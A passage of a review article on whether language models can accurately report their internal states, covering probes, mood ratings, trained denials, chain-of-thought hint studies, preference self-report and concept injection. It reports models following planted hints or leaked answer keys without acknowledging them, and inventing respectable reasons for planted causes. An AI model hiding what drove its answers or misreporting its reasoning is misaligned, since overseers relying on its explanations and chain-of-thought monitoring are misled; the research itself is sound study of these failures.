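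Those probes estimated facts, and the evidence is mixed on whether activations also reveal that an answer is wrong. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used fifty questions with known answers to find a direction in the activations of five small models that separates right answers from wrong ones. On multiple-choice science questions, choosing the answer furthest along this direction was right 10 to 32 percentage points more often than choosing the answer to whose wording the model assigned the highest probability. For judging single answers, which was tested in one model, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for those probabilities. But it did not help in choosing among answers that a model had written freely to trivia questions. Other recent work shows that how well a probe appears to perform depends heavily on the baseline it is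 compared with.

A probe on a model's activations can seem to predict whether an answer will be correct when it is only detecting the type of question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used three categories of question, on which accuracy was 62%, 33% and 20%. Overall, the probe was 2.4 percentage points better than the best prediction from features of the prompt. It was 3.0 points better within one category and 2.5 points worse within another. Results varied by three to six points from one part of the data to another, so these differences could easily be noise.

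The paper's explanation is that the network determines whether it refuses to answer, so its activations must contain that decision in some form. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts outside the network. A network that has learned a false date may process it exactly as it processes a true one, in which case a probe could not detect the error.

A second baseline is everything visible in the output, including the probabilities of the words. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to an error detector that already used this information. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether certain identifiers exist in a database, it rose by less than 0.005, but that detector was already close to perfect. All the gains were statistically reliable, so the activations contained some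 information that the output didn't. Only Llama's gain on the multiple-choice questions was clearly large enough to pass the paper's stricter test.

A test of whether a model has privileged access to facts about itself should compare it with other models. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On a standard evaluation, probes on that model's own activations did no better than probes on other models' activations. The researchers suspect that this is because models mostly get the same questions right, so any model's activations will show which questions are hard. This agreement could hide an advantage of using the model's own activations, so questions on which models disagree are a fairer test.

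These studies compare probes with questions, probabilities and other models more than with written confidence ratings. A probe may therefore still be more useful than a model's written "95", as the finding about clustered ratings suggests. But some of its advantage could come from undoing the rounding or recognising hard questions, neither of which requires hidden knowledge about the particular answer.

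### Asking a model how happy it is

Martorell's study tests whether a model's ratings of its mood track anything inside the network. Its two versions reach opposite conclusions. The first, from March 2026, found that a small Llama model's ratings correlated with probe readings, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76, and presented numerical self-report as a workable way to monitor a model's states. The revised version, *Don't Ask*, from October 2026, advises against using the ratings unless someone has first shown that they track the state of interest.

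The revision covers eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Topics ranged from baking sourdough to a rejected job application. After each reply, the researchers inserted a request such as "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9", recorded the answer and removed the request before continuing, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

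The single digit a model prints is too crude for this purpose, because small models give the same one or two digits nearly every time. Martorell therefore used the probabilities of all ten digits:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If a model gives 5 a probability of 70% and 6 a probability of 30%, the method records an unrounded rating of 5.3. The model's most likely answer is 5, so the ratings in the study are not quite what a user would see.

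Each of the four states has its own probe. To build the one for happiness, Martorell had the model answer neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once when told to be sad and once when told to be happy. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the model's activations lie along it. As a check, a second AI model compared replies steered in opposite directions and correctly picked the happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive one at a rate well above chance.

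The timing of the probe reading is crucial. Monitoring calls for a reading taken during the conversation, before anyone asks for a rating. The study compares that reading with one taken as the model begins to answer the rating question. In the table, a match of 1 would mean that the rating rises by one standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in the probe reading. The last column shows how far the reading at the start of the rating answer is from the reading at the start of the next ordinary reply when no rating question is asked.

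| State | Match before the question | Match after the question | Shift in the probe reading (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.8 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.3 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.1 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | +3.0 |

The ratings were almost unrelated to the model's measured state before the question. They were related to its state after the question, at least for happiness and interest, but the question itself had shifted the measured state a long way. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it about as much, so the subject of the question wasn't the cause. A model is probably in a different state when it is about to write only a digit than when it is about to write a friendly paragraph.

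The question was about "right now", so in one sense the model did answer it. Martorell therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing its last reply, but this raised the match with the earlier state by 0.05 at most. From the first turn of a conversation to the tenth, the average happiness rating rose by 0.7 points while the probe reading fell by 0.6 standard deviations.

(The figures in the table leave out this gradual drift, which the first version of the study may not have done. That can't be the whole reason for the reversal, because with the drift left in, the revision has more significant negative relations than positive ones, 11 against seven. The two versions also differ in their conversations, models and statistics.)

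To test whether the state causes the rating, Martorell steered the models by adding or subtracting the probe's direction throughout the conversation and the answer. The rating changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in the opposite direction in two. Steering toward happy instead of sad raised the happiness rating by 2.1 points on average, and the other ratings changed by about one point.

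This is evidence of grounding, but random directions of the same size also moved the ratings. In the Llama model with three billion parameters, the probe's direction moved the interest, focus and impulsivity ratings more than any of the 20 random directions did, but seven of the random directions moved the happiness rating more than the probe's direction did. In the smallest Llama model, happiness was the only rating that the probe's direction moved more than every random direction did.

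The effect also depends on when the steering is applied. In the three-billion-parameter model, steering only the previous reply barely changed the ratings, although it pushed the probe readings for that reply far outside their normal range. Steering from the question onwards produced most or all of the full effect. The rating therefore depends on activations at the moment of answering, and there is little sign that it reflects the model's earlier state. Steering at that moment may also simply make a higher digit more likely, just as stimulating the right neurons could make a model end a sentence with "love".

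The ratings also failed to separate one state from another. A model's rating of one state often matched the probe for a different state better than the probe for the state it was rating. When a model rated itself as happy, it tended to rate itself as interested too, even though the probe readings for the two states were not positively related. Its ratings of itself also resembled its ratings of how the user seemed, with matches of 0.27 to 0.38. A model would produce much the same pattern if it simply rated the mood of the whole conversation. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user better, but their ratings did not reflect the particular state any better.

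Martorell concludes that the models can use information about their internal states when they report on them, but that the report is unreliable when the question disturbs the state. This conclusion depends on probes that may measure the tone of the model's writing instead of a state behind it. The reading after the question comes from the same computation that produces the rating, which may partly explain why the two match. The models are also small. For much larger ones, Martorell points to Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which found at most moderate correlations between numerical ratings of sentiment and readings from emotion probes. Those readings, too, came only after the question.

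With confidence ratings, the act of asking seems less likely to change what is being reported. In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which Martorell also cites, asking for confidence along with a multiple-choice answer barely changed the probabilities of the answers.

### Trained ways of talking about oneself

These answers are also influenced by the way a model learns to speak when its developer turns it into an assistant. Maczan found that the chat template alone can switch open models between disclaimers and phrases such as "I feel". Removing the disclaimer direction from a model's activations reduced the disclaimers, and adding it restored them. Maczan concludes that a model's description of itself should not be taken literally and that studies of introspection need to control for the template.

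A numerical rating hides this influence but may not remove it. Martorell's models had to reply with only a digit, and the ten digits together received 99.9% of the probability on average, so the models had no room to add a disclaimer. A tendency to sound modest or cheerful could still affect which digit they gave. One could test this by collecting the same ratings with and without the template, or by steering along the disclaimer direction and checking whether the number changes.

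When the format does leave room for denial, the rate of denial varies widely. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment" and responded to it. It then described the quality of its thinking during the task and rated it from 1 to 10 on 16 scales, such as one between "automatic" and "intentional". An AI judge recorded whether the model denied having preferences at the start or experiences at the end, and people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts.

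Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences in 18.0% of the final surveys. The averages conceal some abrupt changes within a conversation:

| Model | Denial at the first question | Denial in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |

Models in the Qwen 3.5 family had denial rates of 82% to 95% on both questions, while 84 of the 115 models had rates of 25% or less on both. Seven models denied having preferences at first but then mostly answered the survey without a denial.

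DeTure suggests that the structured survey triggers trained denial more strongly than an open question does. The survey also came later and covered a different topic, so the rating scales may not be the cause. Among models that had denied nothing at first, 9.8% of conversations with a writing prompt about consciousness ended in a denial, compared with 16.2% of the others. The models chose the prompts themselves, so the prompts may not have caused the difference.

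The claim that training produces the denials is an inference, since the benchmark doesn't compare models before and after that training. The inference is plausible because models from different companies answer identical questions so differently. DeTure goes further and calls the denials misrepresentation. But the benchmark doesn't independently measure the states that the models deny or rate. It can show that a model gives incompatible accounts of itself within three turns, but not which account, if either, is accurate. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), whom Martorell cites, used classifiers trained on the activations of models that denied being sentient, and found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

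## What it says drove its decisions

Someone who asks a model why it preferred one job applicant to another usually has nothing to check the answer against. Researchers address this by supplying the cause themselves. For example, if a model switches its answer to C when someone adds a note that the answer is C, the note probably caused the switch. In that case, an explanation that omits the note is incomplete, even if it sounds sensible.

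### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased prompts, for example by arranging the positions of the right answers in a telling pattern or by crediting a suggested answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted with the bias, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned it.

Later models, known as reasoning models, learn in training to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They can use this text to work out the answer, but it often leaves out what influenced them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought without an acknowledgement tended to be longer,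 so the models were not leaving the hints out to save space. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

These rates count only answers that the hint changed. A model that always claimed to have used the hint would therefore score 100%. A complete test would also measure how often a model claims to have used a hint that made no difference to its answer.

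Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and Young used two methods to score whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed unclear cases to three AI judges. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

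| Hint | Acknowledged, by phrase search and judges | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 69% | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 97% | 54% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 60% | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 81% | 78% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 88% | 79% |
| All five | 83% | 70% |

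The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of those cases Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as not relying on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought can mention a hint briefly, then give an independent argument for the same answer. Whether that counts as an honest account depends on what the reader wanted to know. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same cases and concluded that a single acknowledgement rate is not an objective property of a model.

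DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged using hints 39% of the time in a study by Chen and colleagues, but 75% of the time in Young's study, which used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Young's hints were more explicit, the judges differed and the hosted model may have changed, so comparisons within Young's study are safer. Rates there still ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

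People who read only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this gap suppression, although a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Newer models and harder hints

Anthropic publishes a report, called a system card, with each new model. In several of the 2025 cards, it said that hint tests were no longer informative because the models now rarely followed hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a write-up of experiments at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. All 30 models it covers, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than those tested in 2025, but much more often than the "essentially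 not at all" reported in one system card. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint and rarely mentioned the hints they followed, whereas GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often.

All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints they had followed more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from models that did not need the right hint. A right hint could change an answer only if the model had first got the question wrong, but models sometimes solve such a question when asked again without a hint. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 31% of the time. In those cases, the hint may not have influenced the answer, so the model may have had nothing to report. When the experimenter dropped every question that a model solved in any of five attempts without a hint, the gap shrank to 19 points.

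The rest of the gap may be real. Young describes a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, possibly because a wrong hint conflicts with its own working and has to be addressed, while a right hint agrees with that working and needs no comment.

The newer results are less certain than the older ones in one respect, because most of the recent closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, and the summary could leave out a hint that the reasoning mentioned. The results also depend on which model judges the transcripts. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgements in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts, and its figure was close to the one from 2025. An automated research system ran the human-designed experiments, and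 the human author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

Models also behave differently when a hint takes some work to use. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot compared plain hints with coded ones on 11 models. A coded hint might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

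When given a plain hint, models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint in their reasoning 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that option with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap. For coded hints, the largest gap was five points, and models that followed one usually wrote out the decoding, as expected if they needed the written steps to reach the answer. But some models could decode certain hints without writing anything, and even then they left the hint out of their reasoning less than 30% of the time, so needing to write the steps down is only part of the explanation.

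Models that work as agents are influenced by many sources besides the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained evidence that the user leaned one way, for example liberal or conservative. This evidence came in the user's message or through a tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

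Gema and colleagues checked whether the models' reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the user's views alone did not count. Among answers that matched the user's leaning, every model recorded such a decision less often when the evidence of that leaning came through a tool, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and up to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the leaning from raw material. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often.

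Some of these answers may have matched by chance. Each scenario appeared with both leanings, so a model that ignored the user and always took the same side would match half the time. The actual rates ranged from 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Matches were rarest for raw material that came through a tool, so disclosure may be low there partly because the cues had little effect.

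### Asking for the reason directly

A model that omits a hint from its chain of thought has not denied using it, so Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models outright. Unusually, they also planted the cause in the model's own reasoning. For example, they might ask a model to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and insert a sentence about avoiding Einstein into its reasoning. The stated reason was either extreme (the model hates humans) or mild (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name).

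The three open models included the expected name in more than 99% of their lists without the insertion and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the model why the name was missing. The table shows how often the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Extreme reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18% | 71% |
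| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 14% |

Otherwise the models usually made up something respectable, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. The researchers report asking a follow-up question about every list, including those that contained the name, for which the question made no sense. DeepSeek-R1 kept the name in 44% of its lists after the mild reason. If none of those replies counted as disclosures, it gave the real reason for about 63% of the lists that left the name out. The same adjustment raises its rate for the extreme reason to only 7%.

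Training against offensive statements is a likely cause of the difference between the two columns. Lack of access cannot explain it, because Qwen3-235B usually reported a reason from its earlier reasoning when that reason was mild. One reply about Einstein described an "emotionally charged instruction" in the model's private reasoning. A model might also disown a sentence that someone else inserted, but that would not make its explanation about a variety of fields true.

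Models also leave out causes that researchers did not plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that justify answers to ordinary questions without mentioning a systematic bias behind those answers. Reasoning models did this too, but less often than others.

### Preferences with random weights

The best evidence that models can describe what drives their decisions comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, then asked the models to state those preferences as numbers.

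The preferences belonged to 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. After rescaling the attributes, the researchers scored each option:

score of an option = sum over the five attributes of (weight × value)

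The character chose the option with the higher score. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character but never showed it the weights. To find out what the model had learned, they gave it 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights that best explained its answers. These learned weights are the ground truth, and they correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

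In separate conversations, the models rated how heavily they were weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100, without stating a choice, so they had no earlier choices to look back at.

Knowing what most people like couldn't help the models either, because the weights were random. Macbeth was as likely to want a small, dark condo with a low ceiling as a large, bright one. Without the fine-tuning, the original models could only guess when asked the same questions. Their reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini.

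| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in self-report as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers also trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models had to apply a general skill to weights that nobody had stated to them. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80. That suggests much better self-knowledge than Nisbett and Wilson found in their stocking study, though people in that study had to name an influence that nobody had suggested to them.

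An invented example shows what a correlation of about 0.75 means for a single decision. Suppose a model has learned the weights in the second column and reports those in the third. The last two columns describe two condos on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | Learned weight | Reported weight | Condo A | Condo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | −20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
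| Natural light | 80 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Quiet | 40 | −10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Walkability | −30 | −40 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Score with learned weights** | | | **43** | **20** |
| **Score with reported weights** | | | **44** | **8** |

The model chooses A, and its report correctly predicts that choice. The report is right that light matters most and that smaller condos score higher, but it understates how much floor area lowers the score and gives quiet the wrong sign. If A is as noisy as possible and B is as quiet as possible, the learned weights give 31 to A and 36 to B, so the model chooses B. The reported weights still favour A, by 47 to 4. Anyone relying on the report would predict most choices correctly but be badly wrong about those decided by noise.

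Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences the models already had, such as what GPT-4o thinks Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. Training in self-report raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. They take this as evidence that the skill extends beyond preferences instilled by fine-tuning. But these weights were not random, so the earlier safeguard does not apply. A model that uses common sense to choose Valjean's cereal can also use it to describe the choice, and the training may only have taught the model to use the numerical scale better. It would be useful to compare the results with those of an outside model given the same training.

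### How accurate reports emerge

The 2025 experiment used closed models, so its researchers could not look inside them. In October 2026, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated it with open Qwen3 models of several sizes. For this repeat, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They trained it only on choices, not on reports.

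The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well before it could describe its choices.

| Training steps | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate. Those with four and eight billion parameters tended to report the reverse of their real preferences, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

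The accuracy of the reports appears to depend on where in the network the preferences sit. The researchers removed the adapter from one layer after another to see when the choices and reports changed. In the version with accurate reports, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than in the version with inaccurate ones. This is probably because the parts of the network that put things into words can use only information available before they run.

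A further experiment supports this. The 14-billion-parameter model gave poor reports when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became much more accurate. Training only the later layers did not have this effect, so training fewer layers was not enough by itself.

The researchers then looked for a sign of accurate reporting that would not require anyone to read the report. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to a choice and how much it contributed to the reported weights. This produced two long lists of numbers, a and b, which they compared:

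similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

A value of 1 means that deciding and reporting rely on the same parts in the same proportions, and a value near 0 means the two patterns are unrelated. Across 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, the average was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most heavily on layer 38 in both groups. Deciding also relied most heavily on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

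The researchers also tested the overlap directly by switching on only the parts most important for one task and measuring how much of the other task's behaviour returned. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount. This is causal evidence that their reports are grounded, because deciding and reporting share parts.

The signature cannot yet certify an individual model. The scores in the accurate group had a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.10 in the inaccurate group. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.2 would pass about 70% of the accurate models and 12% of the inaccurate ones. The researchers also built every accurate model on the version with 3,000 training steps and every inaccurate one on the version with 1,000, so the longer training could explain some of the difference in similarity. When they compared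 characters within the earlier version alone, accuracy and similarity still correlated, but only at 0.20.

The delay also may not occur in all models. In Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, accurate reports either developed along with the choices or never appeared. But in that model too, accurate reporting was associated with preferences in earlier layers.

### Predicting, describing and explaining oneself

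In a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues, models predicted their own hypothetical behaviour better than other models predicted it. This was less demanding than reporting what drove a decision because, as Plunkett and colleagues point out, it tested what a model would do and not why. A model could have passed by simulating itself.

Betley and colleagues (2025) studied self-reports that come closer to a model's reasons. They fine-tuned models on examples of choices that shared a broad tendency, such as always taking the riskier option, without describing the tendency. The models later described it with significant accuracy when asked about themselves without the examples in the prompt. They therefore could not have read the tendency off the prompt or repeated a description from the fine-tuning data. However, a single trait is easier to get right by chance than five numbers. If researchers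 trained half of a set of models to seek risk and the other half to avoid it, and every model called itself risk-seeking, half of them would be right.

According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Li and colleagues found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model needs significantly less training data to learn to explain itself than to learn to explain another model. This suggests that having the relevant information inside the same network helps. It doesn't show that a model without this training uses that information when someone asks it a question.

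Another proposal is to train models to give explanations that match what they do. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for self-consistency, describes a test in which a researcher takes the factors that a model's reasoning presents as decisive, changes them in the question, and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model attributes its choice of condo to natural light, for example, it should be less likely to choose a darker version of the same condo. The same test can supply a training signal.

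Plunkett and colleagues are wary of training a leading model directly on its chain of thought, since this could reward deceptive reasoning that looks acceptable. They suggest training models to describe their decisions separately, in the hope that this also improves the chain of thought. Either kind of training could change how a model makes decisions rather than how it explains them. When Hong and colleagues rewarded models for matching their written multiplication to their internal process, the models changed the internal process.

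### Stored habits or observed decisions

The main objection to the evidence from random weights is that a model may report its habits correctly without observing any of its decisions. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could store something like the fact that Macbeth dislikes large condos. When asked for the weights, the model could retrieve that fact just as it retrieves the capital of France. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They did not test whether the models introspect, and they note that learning the preferences might itself have created a disposition to report them correctly.

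The October 2026 results answer part of the objection. If practice at choosing were enough to produce matching descriptions, Qwen's reports should have improved along with its choices, but they lagged far behind. The shared machinery also makes it unlikely that accurate models rely on a separate self-description that happens to match their behaviour. Whatever stores the preference seems to feed both the choice and the report, which is enough to meet the definition of a grounded report.

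These results don't establish that the models monitor their own decisions. A stored preference could shape both their choices and their reports without the network ever representing the act of choosing, so it remains open whether any internal state meets Lindsey's requirement of metacognitive representation. The models also reported their weights without making a choice, so there was no particular decision to monitor.

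Stored knowledge of a habit helps predict what a model will usually do, but it fails when something unusual drives one decision. For example, a model with stored knowledge that it favours bright condos might cite the light even when it followed a leaked answer key. This would fit the experimental results, in which models report lasting preferences better than the influence of one-off hints. But the experiments also differ in method. Most hint studies check whether the model mentions the cause unprompted, whereas Plunkett and colleagues named the five attributes and asked for a number for each.

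Researchers could combine the designs by training in a set of random weights, overriding them in a single choice and then asking the model what drove that choice. A model relying on stored habits would give its usual weights, while one with access to the decision should report the override. The override would have to leave no trace in the text, or the model could infer it by reading.

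## Naming a concept injected into its activations

In concept injection, a researcher adds a pattern for some concept, such as bread, to a model's activations, then asks whether the model notices an injected thought and what it is about. The prompt is the same with or without the pattern, so the model can't infer the concept from the text. Because the researcher chose the concept, they can check the model's answer against it, which is usually not possible for questions about moods and motives. Lindsey introduced the test in 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) calls it "a kind of targeted digital neurosurgery".

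### How the injection works

To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply. Repeating this with 100 other words gave an average to subtract:

v = activations for the concept − average activations for the baseline words

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common. The remainder, v, is a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with the concept. To inject it, the researcher multiplies it by a strength α and adds it to the activations h at the chosen layer:

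h′ = h + αv

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations for "bread" are (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the baseline average is (1.0, 0.5, 0.0). Subtracting the baseline gives v = (1.0, 0.0, −1.0). Injecting v at a strength of 2 changes activations of (0.3, 1.2, 0.4) to (2.3, 1.2, −1.6).

A trial with this vector has four steps:

1. A message tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model's reply is fixed as "Ok."
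2. A second message asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The researcher starts adding αv just before this question.
3. The model writes its answer while the injection continues.
4. Another AI model grades the answer. "Yes, it's about bread" counts as a detection with the right name, "Yes, it's about an apple" as a detection with the wrong name, and "No" as a miss.

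If the researcher adds the same vector strongly enough during an ordinary conversation, the model starts talking about bread. This helps confirm that the vector stands for bread, although it may carry other meanings too. This effect also makes the results hard to interpret, because a model already inclined to say "bread" may give the right answer without detecting the vector.

### What Claude reported

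Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and injection strength. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent and name the right concept, and the model had to say it detected an injection before or while mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at their best settings. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one.

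A model that always claimed to detect the same one of the 50 words would be right 2% of the time, so 20% is well above guessing. But ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 33%, and choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the result. Zero false alarms in 100 trials are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

Some successful answers included details that the experiment could not confirm. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 named the concept and added that it was "specifically Orion and the Big Dipper". The vector came from the general word, and nothing in the method singled out those two. They are among the best-known star patterns, so the model could easily have drawn them from general knowledge. In other trials, the model described emotional reactions to the injection, and Lindsey had no way to check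 those either.

Opus 4.1 sometimes named a concept even when no right answer existed. Lindsey injected random vectors, which stand for no known concept, at a much higher strength. The model claimed to notice something in nine of 100 trials. It named things such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", in no apparent pattern, with both these vectors and reversed concept vectors. Lindsey suspects the model made up the content, but allows that it may really have detected something.

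### Larger tests and the word "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They added 771 common nouns to Lindsey's 50 words, for 821 concepts in total. They tested each concept at several layers and strengths, running 61,575 trials for Qwen and 26,272 for Llama.

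The table shows the layers with the lowest and highest rates. Incoherent answers are left out, and the rates are averages over the strengths.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept | "Apple" as a share of wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% (layer 80) to 53.9% (layer 30) | 1.3% (layer 80) to 13.9% (layer 70) | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% (layer 70) to 31.7% (layer 30) | 0.7% (layer 80) to 12.9% (layer 30) | 21.3% |

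Neither model claimed a detection without an injection, although Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

Qwen gave a wrong name 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those names were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong name, and "dog" ranked high for both models. Lederman and Mahowald leave the cause open. One possible explanation is that "apple" is the word Qwen gives when it has to come up with one. Asked to "name a word" with no injection, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. But the probability falls to 2% when Qwen is asked for the first word that comes to mind, and it never exceeded 0.014% at any layer when Qwen was given the injection prompt without an injection. Llama almost never answers "apple" to "name a word", but still gives it more than any other wrong name when asked about an injected concept.

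Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. The models then supply a word, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers supplied a reason. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, as one would expect of default words.

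They also argue that a mechanism sensitive to content would produce wrong names related to the injected concept. The grading weakens this argument. The grader, Claude 3 Haiku, was told to be very lenient and accept loosely related words, such as "cold" for "snow", so it counted near misses as correct and only unrelated words as wrong. However, lenient grading can't explain why so many of the wrong answers were the same word.

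The detection rates are also hard to interpret. When a concept was injected at layer 30 at the highest strength, Qwen also claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time, and it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16% of coherent answers. It reported injected thoughts more often than either at that layer, but at many other layers it reported injections into another model about as often as into itself. An earlier version of the paper treated layers where those two rates differed widely as evidence of direct access to internal states. Lederman and Mahowald withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt also lowered Qwen's reports about itself. Whether Qwen detects more than an anomaly is a separate question from whether the names it gives are informative.

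### Right names without access

A model's default word will sometimes match the injected concept by luck. Suppose it says "elephant" whenever it notices something. "Elephant" is one of the 821 concepts, so if each is injected equally often, the model will be right at most this often:

guessing baseline = 1 / 821 ≈ 0.12%

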